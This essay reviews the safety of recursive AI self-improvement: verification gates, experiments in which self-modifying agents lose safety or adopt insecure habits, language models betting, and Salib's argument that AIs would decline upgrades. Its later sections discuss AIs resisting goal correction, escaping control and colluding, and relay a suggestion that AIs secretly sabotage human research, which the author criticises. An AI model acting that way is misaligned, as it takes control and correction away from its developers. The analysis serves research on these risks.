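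The budget overstates the danger when most proposals are safe, because the gate can falsely accept a proposal only if it is unsafe. In one of Scrivens's test systems, about 19% of random changes were safe. At that rate, a gate with a budget of 1 would accept about 17 good changes in a million proposals and have a 44% chance of accepting no bad ones. Accepting a bad change also need not mean ruin if the system has kept something in reserve that can replace it.

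The assumed difference of one standard deviation matters even more. In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) measured differences of only 0.06 to 0.09 in three simulated robots. At 0.09, the ceiling for a million proposals is below two. But his classifiers judged a robot's controller from its parameters, not from how the robot moved. A developer would normally run the new version to see what it did, and could run it more than once.

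Extra tests help a great deal if their errors are independent. The scores from $k$ such tests, each with a difference of one standard deviation, combine into a score with a difference of $\sqrt{k}$. With a million proposals and a budget of 1, the ceiling rises quickly:

| Independent tests per proposal | Combined difference | Most safe proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 87 |
| 4 | 2 | 2,900 |
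| 9 | 3 | 40,000 |
| 25 | 5 | 597,000 |

The number of tests needed grows slowly. To keep to the schedule $0.01/n^2$ and still accept half of all safe proposals, a gate needs six tests for the first proposal, 32 for the thousandth and 59 for the millionth. This meets both of Scrivens's conditions without contradicting his theorem. The theorem assumes that the evidence about each proposal stays equally informative throughout the series, so it doesn't cover developers who test later proposals more.

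Independence is hard to get, however. If one unsafe change in a thousand has a flaw that none of the tests can reveal, the false acceptance rate can't fall below 0.1%, no matter how many tests the developers run. Suppose 1% of a million proposals are unsafe. The gate would then accept about ten of them, with about a 0.005% chance of accepting none. The danger would therefore compound as it does in the running example.

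### Checking by proof

A proof-based check accepts a change only if it can establish that the change is safe. Its false acceptance rate is zero by construction, so it satisfies the first condition without having to become stricter. Scrivens gives a simple version. Start from a system that is safe in a fixed list of situations, with a margin $m$ to spare. For a robot, $m$ could be its smallest distance from any obstacle. Next, find a number $L$ such that changing the parameters by a distance $x$ never moves the robot's path by more than $Lx$. Any new version within a distance

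$$r = \frac{m}{L}$$

of the original is then safe in all of those situations. The check only has to measure a distance, and never has to run the new version.

For a million proposals, Scrivens compares about 500,000 acceptances by the proof-based check with 87 by the statistical test. The first figure assumes that the check accepts half of all proposals, but the actual share depends on how small the changes are. In a network with 240 parameters that steers a simulated robot around three obstacles, the safe distance was 0.0073. When random changes had a typical size of 0.01 per parameter, about 81% of them were unsafe and the check would have accepted fewer than one in a million. When Scrivens made the changes 30 times smaller, the check accepted all 500. But they were all safe, so accepting everything would have worked just as well. The comparison is therefore unfair to the statistical test,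 which was given large and mostly unsafe changes. It also leaves out how much each accepted change improves the system.

A system that has used up its safe distance can move its centre by verifying its new version from scratch and calculating a new margin and distance. Ten rounds of this improved the simulated robot's performance by 10.4%, about as much as one upgrade in the running example. The margin shrank from 0.36 to 0.05, and the gain per round fell from 1.8% to 0.4%. For a robot arm with no obstacles, the margin grew instead, so a proof-based check doesn't have to stall. When Scrivens put obstacles in the arm's workspace, the margin dropped almost to zero, and in one of five runs the check accepted six unsafe changes out of 400. A sound check should accept none, but in these runs he had estimated $L$ from a sample of changes without proving a bound on it.

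The same weakness appears at larger scale. Scrivens applied the check to the further training of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. The check accepted 158 of 200 training steps by distance alone, and the other 42 got a full safety test of ten hostile prompts. The model passed every time. He then repeated the training with a full test of 50 prompts covering five kinds of attack. The model failed 20 of the 49 full tests, and the final version failed too. Here $L$ was again an estimate, with a safety factor of five. His provable bounds for a model of about this size allow only about two training steps before the next full test.

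That full test is a list of prompts, so it is a statistical test like any other. The proof covers only the distance between one tested version and the next, so any flaw the prompts miss will carry over to the next version. As with the logical axioms in the work on tiling agents, many separate gambles become one gamble on the starting point, which is an improvement if the starting point is sound.

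Scrivens is the only author of both preprints, and nobody appears to have published a reply or critique. The lack of review matters more for the conclusion that safety gates "should be built on verification, not classification" than for the theorems, which are short and mostly follow from textbook results. The experiments add little support for that conclusion. His 18 classifiers failed because each had a roughly constant error rate or ended up rejecting almost everything, and a constant error rate always fails a condition about infinite sums. One of the networks classified its training examples perfectly, but its false acceptance rates still added up to more than 50 over 200 steps.

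### What a proof can cover

A check can only prove a property that someone has written down. Young argues from information theory in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that any specification of an ambiguous concept like "harm" must be incomplete. It is easy to specify that a robot must stay away from a circle, but far harder to specify that a successor still wants what its predecessor wanted.

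Proof-based checks may also reject too much. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that any fixed verifier that never falsely accepts a case has a complexity threshold, beyond which it can't certify cases that do comply with the policy. If upgrades make a system more complex, a fixed proof-based gate could therefore block good ones, which would put Scrivens's second condition in doubt for proofs as well. Developers could strengthen the verifier as the system grows, but somebody would have to check that upgrade too.

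Existing proof-checked gates cover small parts of a system. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a release gate that proves its properties by checking every reachable state, of which there are between 72 and 291. The proofs cover the logic that coordinates the system, manages its memory and accepts changes, but not the learned components, where a change of goals would occur. The evidence that the gate works while the system improves comes from a single run, which the developers graded themselves. They plan to invite outsiders to attack it.

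### Upgrades that damage the ability to learn

Even an accurate test of performance can approve a series of changes that leaves the system worse off. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study an agent that modifies itself whenever it can prove that the change raises its utility on the evidence it has. They describe a "utility-learning tension", in which a change can improve the agent's score now but weaken its ability to learn from new data.

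Their example is a program that sorts numbers into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of higher degree can fit more complicated patterns, so raising the degree often improves the program's score on the examples it has seen. With 20 examples, a polynomial of degree 19 can match any labels at all, including random ones. The program can reach that degree through increases that each looked like an improvement, but its perfect score is then no evidence that it will classify the next example correctly.

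Wang and colleagues measure this flexibility by the largest number of examples that a family of predictors can label in every possible way, which they call its capacity. They prove that an agent keeps a general guarantee that it can learn if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of everything its upgrades could lead to. Their proposed gate accepts a change only if it improves results on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps capacity under a cap that depends on the amount of training data. This gate also gives up some good upgrades for safety, because the cap blocks them.

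The guarantee is demanding because it must hold for every possible source of data. An agent that loses it may still learn in practice. Large neural networks, for example, often do well on new examples even though they could memorise random labels. The proof also assumes that the data always come from the same source, which an AI that keeps taking on new kinds of work can't count on. Losing the ability to learn is ruin only if the agent can't return to a simpler version of itself. But an agent that judges itself by the data it already has may never do so, because the simpler version would score lower on that data.

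## What have experiments with AI systems measured?

The 1% risk in the running example is an assumption, and warnings about repeated self-modification often rest on similar ones. For example, *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that a 1% loss of safety compliance per generation becomes a 40% loss after 50 generations ($1 - 0.99^{50}$). Measuring the risk would require counting an AI system's upgrades and how many of them it never recovered from. Researchers have done something like this with small agents that rewrite their own code.

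### Agents that rewrite their own code

An early example is Gödel Agent, a program that uses a language model to rewrite its own code as it runs, including the code that does the rewriting. Yin, Wang and colleagues (*Gödel Agent*, 2024) gave it a simple method for solving problems and let it test and change itself. Using GPT-3.5, which is now obsolete, it raised its score on a multilingual mathematics test from 28% to 64%.

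They then ran the process 100 times on the same test. The agent stopped unexpectedly in 4% of runs, usually because it had damaged the part of its code that makes improvements. Its performance dropped at some point in 92% of runs, and in 14% it finished worse than it started.

The runs that stopped look most like ruin, because the agent could make no further improvements. But the 4% rate is per run, and each run contains many changes. Yin and colleagues allowed up to 30 rounds per run in their main experiments. If all 100 runs lasted 30 rounds, 4% per run corresponds to about 0.14% per round, and if they lasted five, to about 0.8%. Four cases are also too few to estimate the rate precisely, since a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 10% per run could plausibly have produced them.

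Yin and colleagues could recover from any of these failures by restarting the original program. Most drops in performance were temporary, because the agent could undo a change or try another, with help from error messages. Without its error-handling tool, it scored only 49% on the test.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later system, keeps an archive of coding agents. It repeatedly picks one, has it modify its own code, tests the result and considers it for the archive. Rong He (2026) analysed the system's public logs in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* On SWE-bench, a test of real software repairs, only 49% of self-modifications produced a working agent. At that rate, if any failure had meant ruin, the chance of surviving ten modifications would have been 0.08%. But the system discarded the broken agents and continued from others.

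The share of working agents rose from 43% in the first half of the run to 55% in the second. In a comparison run, where the original agent made all the changes to its descendants, the share fell from 42% to 23%. An editor that stays the same seems to become less reliable as the agents it edits change. This is a small-scale version of Conitzer's worry about people approving changes they no longer understand. But each figure comes from a single run.

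A typical modification fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6 others, and the score rose by 1.1 percentage points on average, far from a dependable 10% gain. In a third run, without the archive, each working agent replaced its parent whether or not it scored higher. The score started at 20% and never passed 23.3% in 80 attempts, while with the archive it reached 50%. He also simulated modifications that help and harm equally on average, and choosing among archived agents was enough to raise the best score to about 51%. The archive is a reserve in the sense used earlier, and here it may account for most of the improvement as well as the survival.

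The logs also provide evidence about the assumption that gains multiply. Better agents did not gain more from a modification than worse ones, and the average gain shrank by about two points per ten generations. An agent with linear utility would eventually stop upgrading if its gains kept shrinking like this. But a benchmark score can't exceed 100% and reflects only part of an agent's ability, so the same agents might show a different pattern on another measure.

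### Does behaviour get worse at a steady rate?

An agent can keep working while its behaviour gets worse. The total damage then depends on whether each round does as much harm as the one before.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found both gradual and sudden declines in safety. They had two versions of a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, train themselves on coding problems that the models had made up. Over 200 training steps, the share of harmful requests that the models handled safely gradually fell. The safety of a customer-service agent that stored its past cases was stable for 50 rounds but had collapsed by round 60. In between, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it and started to associate refunds with good ratings.

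The customer-service agent is closer to the running example, in which nothing goes wrong for a long time and then one step does lasting damage. But that experiment was only one simulated series, with ten test questions at each check.

Shao and colleagues' most striking result came from an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a much larger model. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it had any stored experience, and 54.4% after three rounds of summarising what it had learned from ordinary software repairs. They tested this agent only before and after, so the refusal rate could have fallen by about 18% in each round or collapsed in a single round. Gong and colleagues note that, in general, identifying cumulative harm requires looking at the intermediate states.

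*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports results for every round. Its agent solves mathematics problems either by reasoning alone, for a penalty of 0.2 units, or with a coding tool, for a penalty of 0.7. A correct answer to a hard problem earns 5 units, so the tool is worth using on hard problems whenever it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. In each round, the agent first works through easy problems, which rarely need the tool, and then faces hard ones. Its parameters stay fixed, and it learns only from a record of earlier results in its prompt.

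The experiment compared the ordinary Qwen3-4B model with two versions given extra training in using the tool. One learned from pairs of better and worse responses (a method called DPO), and the other from rewards for correct answers and tool use (GRPO). The table shows how often each model used the tool on hard problems.

| Agent | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
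| Qwen3-4B | 45% | 53% | 38% | 33% | 27% | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59% | 59% | 45% | 37% | 38% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57% | 41% | 33% | 27% | 22% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59% | 48% | 45% | 46% | 50% | 47% |

The GRPO agent's tool use fell gradually, although Han and colleagues describe the change as a tipping point. The agent lost between 17% and 28% of its remaining tool use in each round, with the largest loss in the first. That is roughly the constant proportional loss used in the compounding arithmetic. GPT-4.1-mini's tool use fell by about 11 points in the first round and then levelled off. The GRPO agent's accuracy on hard problems also fell, from 59% to 45%, but unevenly. Five rounds are too few to tell whether its tool use would have kept falling towards zero. Using a tool too rarely is also a mild kind of misalignment, not ruin.

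In a second experiment, eight agents played three rounds of a game in which they could collude. If enough of them colluded, each colluder's capital grew by 20%, and otherwise each colluder lost 20%. When two or four colluders were enough, collusion spread from round to round, even among agents that Han and colleagues had trained to avoid it. When it took six or eight, early failures discouraged the agents from colluding. So the same agents can behave worse or better over successive rounds, depending on what their environment rewards.

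The most reassuring results come from Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*. They put the model Qwen3-8B through up to 20 improvement cycles on each of 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthful question answering. They measured drift by scoring how much each answer differed from the model's first one in meaning, vocabulary, structure and statistical distribution. The combined score rose at first, then levelled off within three to five cycles at roughly 0.35 to 0.40, below a warning threshold of 0.44. Quality rose by 18% in coding and 17% in mathematics, but by only 4% in truthfulness. All 170 violations of the rules they had set occurred in the truthfulness tasks, and more than half were fabrications.

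This is weak evidence that drift stops by itself. A run ended if its drift score passed the threshold, so the data could hardly include runaway drift. Sahoo and colleagues had no comparison group without monitoring. Each cycle only prompted the model to revise its answer using feedback on the last attempt, which is more like editing a draft than upgrading a system. The score also counts a correction as drift, because a corrected answer differs from the first one. The paper gives the share of tasks that settled down as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

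Another problem with before-and-after comparisons is that they may show that an agent is less safe after modifying itself without showing that a modification caused any particular failure. *SEABench* (2026) is a test designed to trace safety failures to particular changes in an agent's instructions, memory and skills. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents tested with *SEABench* became better at their tasks and later failed on safety.

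### Can the damage be undone?

Shao and colleagues tried to repair several of their agents, with partial success. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, compared with 99.4% originally. A third agent's refusal rate had fallen from 36.3% to 5.6% over 20 rounds of optimising how it organised its work, and a safety instruction raised it to 13.1%.

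Removing an agent's memory works better than arguing against what it contains. In one test, leading models with stored experience often took actions that had earned good ratings in the past but harmed the user or the business. None of them did so without the memory. Deleting the memory also deletes anything useful the agent has learned, so the agent loses the gains from its upgrades, much as a gambler who falls back on a reserve has lost earlier winnings. If training has changed the model's parameters, recovery requires a saved copy of the old ones.

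Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent modifies both a working agent and its own procedure for making modifications. Some training tasks involved websites with unofficial security certificates, and the system added a lasting instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean set of tasks.

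That result is evidence against the hope that the fourth or tenth version will find a flaw its designers missed. The clean tasks did not necessarily penalise the insecure habit, so there was little to remove it from later versions.

Safety can also improve with experience. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) examines agents that learn from harmless tasks, such as household chores, and then receive harmful instructions. Pu and colleagues, working with agents of this kind, report that memories of refusing made unsafe actions less likely but led the agents to refuse more legitimate requests. Memories of completing tasks made unsafe actions more likely.

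### Learning to bet by trial and error

Some experiments have studied what happens to agents that modify themselves. Others have tested how AI systems choose when they could lose nearly everything, which bears on whether they would follow any of the rules in the earlier sections.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, usually to maximize its average reward. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, applied a standard algorithm of this kind to Peters's coin game, in which each flip raises the stake by 50% or cuts it by 40%. The program chose what share of its holdings to stake. After 100,000 training episodes, they tested its policy in 100 games of 1,000 rounds, each starting with holdings of 100. They then repeated the training with one change, rewarding the program for increases in the logarithm of its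 holdings.

| Reward during training | Median result | Mean result |
|---|---|---|
| Change in holdings | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in the logarithm of holdings | 5,645 | 15,883 |

The first policy nearly wiped out the typical player. Its mean was also lower than the second's in this test, although the training was meant to maximise the mean. When Baumann and colleagues ran the first policy a million times, its mean rose to about 48,010 because the larger sample included some of the rare runs with enormous winnings.

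Neither program found the best policy by its own standard. The first program's median was about the same as that of a player who always staked 69%. The stake with the highest expected value is 100%, which would leave a median of about 10⁻²¹. The program may have staked less than that because its training seldom included the histories that make the full stake valuable, and training could miss a rare risk of ruin in the same way. A player who always staked the Kelly fraction, 25%, would have a median of about 50,000, nine times the second program's. In some training runs, the program with the logarithmic reward got stuck staking nothing.

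The logarithm suits the coin game, but for other problems Baumann and colleagues propose estimating a suitable transformation from the program's record of past returns. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026), a review of such methods, describes the need for that record as a key limitation. A self-upgrading agent would have only a short record, which would not include its own ruin. Ruin is also impossible in the coin game, since a player who stakes everything and loses still keeps 60%. If a player could lose everything, the programmers would also have to choose a finite penalty for ruin.

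### Language models with a bankroll

Language models face the same problem in a different form, since nobody trains them specifically to bet. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) reports on models playing a simulated slot machine that pays three times the stake 30% of the time, so each dollar staked loses 10 cents on average. When four models could choose the size of their bets, they went bankrupt in 11.5% of games with the plainest prompt. Adding one of five optional pieces of text to the prompt raised the bankruptcy rate to 16.3%, and adding all five raised it to 59.0%.

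Two of the additions gave the payout and the chance of winning, which are enough to work out that the game is unfavourable. Among prompts with the same number of additions, models went bankrupt less often when the prompt included both figures, but some bankruptcies still occurred.

The linear agent accepts ruin because each bet is favourable. This slot machine's bets are unfavourable, so the best stake is zero under linear utility, logarithmic utility and the Kelly criterion. The models that went bankrupt were therefore not following any of the three, and the large effect of the prompt makes it doubtful that they had a stable attitude to risk.

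*KellyBench* (2026) is a harder test in which models are explicitly instructed to maximise long-term growth. They bet on matches in a simulation of the 2023–24 English Premier League football season, using past results, advanced statistics, team line-ups and public odds. They had to build their own forecasting methods, and used their tools 500 to 1,000 times per season. No model made a profit on average over five attempts. The best lost 8%, and many were ruined in some attempts.

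An agent that never placed a bet would have kept its money and beaten every model's average result. Kelly's formula also sets the bet at zero for a bettor with no advantage over the bookmaker. The models may have overestimated their advantage, the error that Thorp warned about, but poor forecasting or careless calculation could also have produced the losses. The models failed to adapt their strategies after losing. *KellyBench* appeared in April 2026, and the most capable models released since might do better.

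In both tests, the models bet simulated money and had no reason to expect that losing it would affect them. Their bets are therefore limited evidence of how they would treat a risk to their own future abilities or goals. The tests do show that a model can be given the odds, or told to maximise growth, and still bet in a way that no rule in the earlier sections recommends.

### The risk of an irrecoverable upgrade

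The risk of ruin per upgrade is the probability that the upgrade fails multiplied by the probability that nobody can recover from the failure. Experiments on self-modifying agents give some idea of how often upgrades fail in small systems. They give almost no information about irrecoverable failures, because the researchers could always restore the original agent. No published experiment appears to have measured how likely an upgrade is to fail irrecoverably in one of the most capable models of its time.

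In a 2026 survey, Pu and colleagues compare studies that range in length from two training cycles to 100 search steps, and they leave open whether safety requirements would hold over longer series. Chen, Wang and Qu reviewed 1,250 papers for another 2026 survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, and classed 60 of them under theory, limits and safety. They call measurement good enough to guide governance "the field's most underpopulated niche", and note that outsiders can observe self-improvement inside the leading companies only through what those companies publish.

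Longer series of upgrades would be necessary even if the companies published everything. If the risk of ruin were 1% per upgrade, a series of 15 upgrades, the length of one study that Pu and colleagues list, would show no failure 86% of the time. Ruling out a constant, independent risk of 1% with 95% confidence would take 299 upgrades without a failure. A company that made ten major upgrades a year would need thirty years to reach that number, and by then its early systems would provide little evidence about the next upgrade.

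## Would a capable AI decline to upgrade itself?

The agents in those experiments upgraded themselves because researchers told them to. Many writers expect an AI with a free choice to do the same, since greater ability helps with almost any goal. The law professor Peter Salib disagrees in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He argues that an improved AI threatens the original just as smarter-than-human AIs threaten humans, and that most AIs able to improve themselves would see this and refuse.

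### Salib's argument

Salib borrows his premises from the standard case that advanced AI endangers humanity. One is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of ability can go with any goal, so a more capable successor may not share its maker's goals. Another is instrumental convergence, that staying in operation and collecting resources help with almost any goal, so a successor with different goals will compete with its maker. In Salib's illustration, an AI that makes paperclips builds a stronger AI to collect steel, and realises its mistake when the steel collector starts to dismantle the paperclip maker's hardware.

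The last premise is that alignment, which means giving a powerful system the goals you intend, is hard. An AI seems to have an advantage over people here, because it may be able to read its own objective function (the code that scored its behaviour in training) and copy it into its successor. Salib gives two reasons why this may not work. First, if the function credits a system only for the paperclips it makes itself, the copy makes the successor a rival. Second, even if the two systems share a single score, a system can learn a goal other than the one its score rewards. Salib cites a program that learned to open chests in an environment where keys were scarce. In a new environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

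An AI trained to make paperclips might come to value bending metal, while its successor, trained on the same score, comes to value casting it. The successor makes more paperclips, but for an AI that cares about bending, the upgrade was a losing bet. To pass on its real goals, the AI would first have to find them among its billions of parameters, and the same problem is one of the main obstacles for people trying to align AI.

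An AI refuses for these reasons only if it can recognise the danger. Salib expects AIs to gain the ability to recognise it first, then the ability to improve themselves, and last the ability to align a successor. Most people can follow the argument that a smarter AI might be dangerous, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability until somebody solves alignment, at least if the choice is left to the AIs.

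### Gans's paperclip maker

The economist Joshua Gans had reached a similar conclusion with a formal model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018). In the model's economy, stronger agents take whatever weaker ones have. A paperclip AI starts with no strength, and Gans assumes that it can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, so to gain power it has to switch on an AI whose goal is to accumulate power.

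Gans says that an agent faces a control problem if the AI it switches on has different interests, wants more resources than the agent can spare, and is stronger. The power-seeking offspring meets all three conditions. It would keep everything, leaving the paperclip AI with no paperclips instead of a few, so the paperclip AI never switches it on. It does switch on research AIs, because they have no power and it can withhold resources from them. So even in this model, the paperclip AI improves its methods and refuses only the upgrades it could not control.

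Gans considers whether the paperclip AI could give its offspring the goal of handing over whatever it seizes. He argues that the offspring could never be certain its work was finished and, because being switched off is irreversible, would have reason to keep running and gathering power. This shows a conflict of interest, but not that the offspring would take everything. Gans concedes that an AI might be able to upgrade itself directly and commit its later self to its original goals, in which case the danger to people would return. He leaves open whether such an AI is possible.

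### Which agents would refuse?

In betting terms, Gans's offspring is an upgrade with a 100% risk of ruin. Even an agent with linear utility would refuse it, so Gans needs no assumption about attitudes to risk. The result changes if the offspring might stay loyal. Suppose a loyal offspring would multiply what the AI values by two, or by a thousand, and a disloyal one would leave the AI with nothing. The table shows the highest risk of disloyalty each agent would accept. The last three agents start 5 units of utility above ruin, as before.

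| Agent | Prize: 2 times the start | Prize: 1,000 times the start |
|---|---|---|
| Linear utility | 50% | 99.9% |
| Square-root utility | 29% | 97% |
| Logarithmic, finite value for ruin | 12% | 58% |
| Risk-aversion coefficient 2 | 9% | 17% |
| Risk-aversion coefficient 3 | 7% | 9% |

A linear agent offered a large enough prize refuses only if it is almost sure to lose control. The agents with coefficients of 2 and 3 have a ceiling on their utility, so no prize would make them accept risks much above 17% and 9%, respectively. For the running example's 10% gain, the highest risk an agent accepts ranges from 9.1% for the linear agent to just under 2% for the last three.

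Salib's conclusion therefore requires more than alignment being hard. Either the risk per upgrade must be high relative to the gain, or the agent's utility function must give great weight to ruin. He gives no figure for the risk and says little about how an AI would weigh it against the gain.

The agent must also have no safe way to stake only part of itself. This is plausible for the upgrades Salib has in mind, because keeping an old copy offers little protection against a more capable successor with different goals. The condition fails if the AI can confine the successor or keep it too weak to do harm, as Gans's paperclip AI does with its research AIs.

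Refusing must also be reasonably safe. Suppose the AI expects its developers to replace it with probability one half if it stays as it is, and that a successful upgrade would save it. The logarithmic agent in the table then has an expected utility of 2.5 if it refuses and a utility of 5.1 if the upgrade succeeds, so it accepts any risk of ruin up to about 51% for a 10% gain. Salib himself notes that developers tend to stop running obsolete models.

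### Upgrades that barely touch the goals

Though retraining may change a system's goals, an AI could also improve by running the same program on faster hardware. Salib accepts that this carries relatively little risk, but replies that it might require something as conspicuous as building a chip factory, which would give people a chance to intervene. He also thinks a very large increase in speed could change the AI's priorities, just as a simulated human brain's priorities might change if it ran so fast that the physical world seemed almost motionless.

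That objection applies less to modest changes. Suppose a hardware upgrade brings a 5% gain with a 0.01% risk of ruin. Even the agent with a risk-aversion coefficient of 3 would make 46 such upgrades, ending up with more than nine times what it started with at a total risk of ruin of about 0.5%. These figures are invented, but they show that an AI can refuse every dangerous upgrade and still become much more capable. It might then be better at judging the upgrades it had refused.

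An AI could also run many copies of itself. Salib objects that copies whose goals refer to themselves ("maximise the metal that *I* bend") become rivals, and that large groups often pursue ends that none of their members share. The AI could reduce both dangers by deleting each copy after a short task, but it would have to ensure that the copies accepted this.

A capable AI might also solve alignment for itself. Salib agrees that it could then improve without this risk, so he predicts a pause, not a permanent halt. Such an AI would be like Everitt and colleagues' ideal agent, which adopts only successors that serve its present goals as well as it does. Salib argues that if alignment turned out to be easy, people would probably solve it soon too. But a method for copying an AI's existing goals into a successor would not necessarily help people who wanted to give the successor different goals.

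### The AIs that go ahead

Even if nearly every AI refused to upgrade itself, the few that didn't could matter more than the rest. In the online discussion *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving*, KvmanThinking (2025) suggested that an AI would already need to be very capable before it could improve itself without changing its goals. The commenter faul_sname replied that if 99 AIs out of 100 decline to build a successor, the hundredth will build one. That AI either doesn't care whether its successor shares its goals or wrongly believes that it will.

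If the AIs decide independently, the chance that at least one upgrades rises with their number. If each of 100 AIs has a 99% chance of refusing, the probability that all of them refuse is 37%. Errors of judgement make an upgrade more likely, because the AI that most underestimates the risk goes first. Suppose the true risk is 20% and ten linear agents are considering an upgrade with a 10% gain. Each should refuse, since the highest risk it should accept for that gain is 9.1%. But if their estimates are spread evenly between 5% and 35%, each has a 14% chance of going ahead by mistake, and the chance that at least one does so is 77%.

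Salib partly answers this objection by arguing that AIs may cooperate better than people. They might be able to inspect one another's code, exact copies can predict one another's actions, and there may be only a few AIs at first. Copies remove the problem of independent decisions, but copies with the same faulty estimate would all go ahead with the upgrade.

KvmanThinking doubted that an AI could pursue goals well enough to improve itself but not care whether its successor shared them. Faul_sname's counterexample was a language model that runs in a loop and uses tools to complete a task. If someone asks it to speed up some GPU code, it will probably do so without asking whether the code will help train a competitor. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another participant, asked why anyone should be confident that systems able to build successors will have utility functions that make them protect their goals.

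This is the weakest point of Salib's argument when applied to current systems. Conitzer, with only ordinary user access, asked an AI to train the largest language model it could. It trained one from a single prompt and, when asked to improve the model, tried many changes, apparently with some success. The new model was far weaker than the AI that built it and so posed no threat to it, which makes this a poor test of whether an AI would refuse. But it does show that a system can carry out the steps of building a model without considering its own future. Salib excludes systems with no awareness of their own goals from his argument, though he regards them as a serious danger if people use them to improve AI.

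Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the opposite view to Salib. "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will," they write in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They give the usual reason, that being smarter helps with whatever you want. This doesn't refute Salib, who agrees that greater ability is useful but argues that it may not serve the original AI's goals.

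Another of their points is more of a problem for Salib's argument. An AI will fix what it currently regards as flaws, and on reflection these may include some of its goals. They give the example of an AI that starts with something like human curiosity and decides to replace it with a colder calculation of what information is worth. The AI would not regard losing that goal as ruin, because it wanted the change. Salib's argument covers only changes that the AI would object to beforehand.

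### Whose ruin?

So far, ruin has mostly meant the loss of whatever the AI values. An upgrade can also help or harm the AI's developers and the rest of humanity, and an outcome that is good for one of the three can be bad for another.

| Result of the upgrade | The AI's present goals | Developers | Humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI breaks and nobody can restore it | ruin | a loss | little or no harm |
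| Developers replace harmful goals with good ones | ruin | a gain | a gain |
| The AI keeps goals that conflict with people's and escapes control | a gain | possible ruin | possible ruin |
| A successor with new, hostile goals escapes control | ruin | possible ruin | possible ruin |

An AI's caution protects humanity only in the last case. If the AI has harmful goals and its developers want to correct them, the same caution gives it a reason to resist. If it learns to preserve its goals perfectly through every upgrade, its risk of ruin disappears, but people whose interests conflict with those goals are worse off. Before considering how likely each case is, Salib likewise rates the danger to people as high whenever an AI can align its successors to itself before it has a reason to pause.

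He also suggests that cautious AIs might stop people from building more capable ones by corrupting researchers' data, putting bugs in their code, damaging their hardware or producing false results that lead to dead ends. Salib presents this as a way AIs could save people from themselves. However, developers whose AI secretly sabotaged their research would already have lost control of it. The AI might also block a successor that was safer for people, since that successor would replace it too.

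Developers' caution is not a perfect substitute. Limited liability caps a company's losses, so a disaster that destroys everybody may cost it no more than one that destroys only the company. Even a company that fears bankruptcy can therefore accept too much risk on other people's behalf.

### The human decision to start

While people decide whether to begin recursive self-improvement, they are the bettors. Conitzer models their decision as a game between two parties, each of which can start the process or refrain. Starting brings a benefit of 1 to the party that starts. Each process also does an expected damage $D$ to both parties, measured in the same units. ($D$ combines the probability of disaster with how bad it would be. If a party thinks ruin is 100 times as bad as the benefit is good, a 1.5% chance of ruin gives $D = 1.5$.)

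If the damage from the two processes adds up, one party's payoffs are as follows:

| | The other starts | The other refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | $1 - 2D$ | $1 - D$ |
| **Refrain** | $-D$ | 0 |

Starting changes a party's payoff by $1 - D$ whatever the other does, so each starts if $D$ is below 1. But if $D$ is above 1/2, both are better off if neither starts than if both do. At $D = 3/4$, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both start and each gets −1/2, when both could have had 0. At $D = 1/4$, both gain from starting, and at $D = 3/2$, even a selfish party has no reason to start.

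The result at $D = 3/2$ changes if the dangers have one shared cause, so that a second process adds no damage to the first. A party that expects the other to start will lose 3/2 by refraining and only 1/2 by joining in. It is stable for both parties to start or for both to refrain, although everyone is better off if both refrain. Conitzer thinks this is closer to the argument that one may as well start because somebody else will. He suggests that people could end up in the worse outcome out of habit, by pushing ahead as they did when the systems were less dangerous. The argument weakens if a second process adds some danger. At $D = 3/2$, joining in is better than refraining only if the second process adds less than two thirds of the damage of the first.

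But nobody knows what $D$ is. When Conitzer's working group tried to list the conditions under which it would be sensible to proceed, members suggested stronger cybersecurity, a deep understanding of alignment, and even making sure that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He concluded that they were imagining different outcomes. Some pictured a stronger version of today's AI, some pictured an AI that runs factories and robots but still thinks in ways people can follow, and others pictured one whose thinking is beyond us. Conitzer writes that "we don't even understand the risks" and that until we do, nobody can claim the process is safe.

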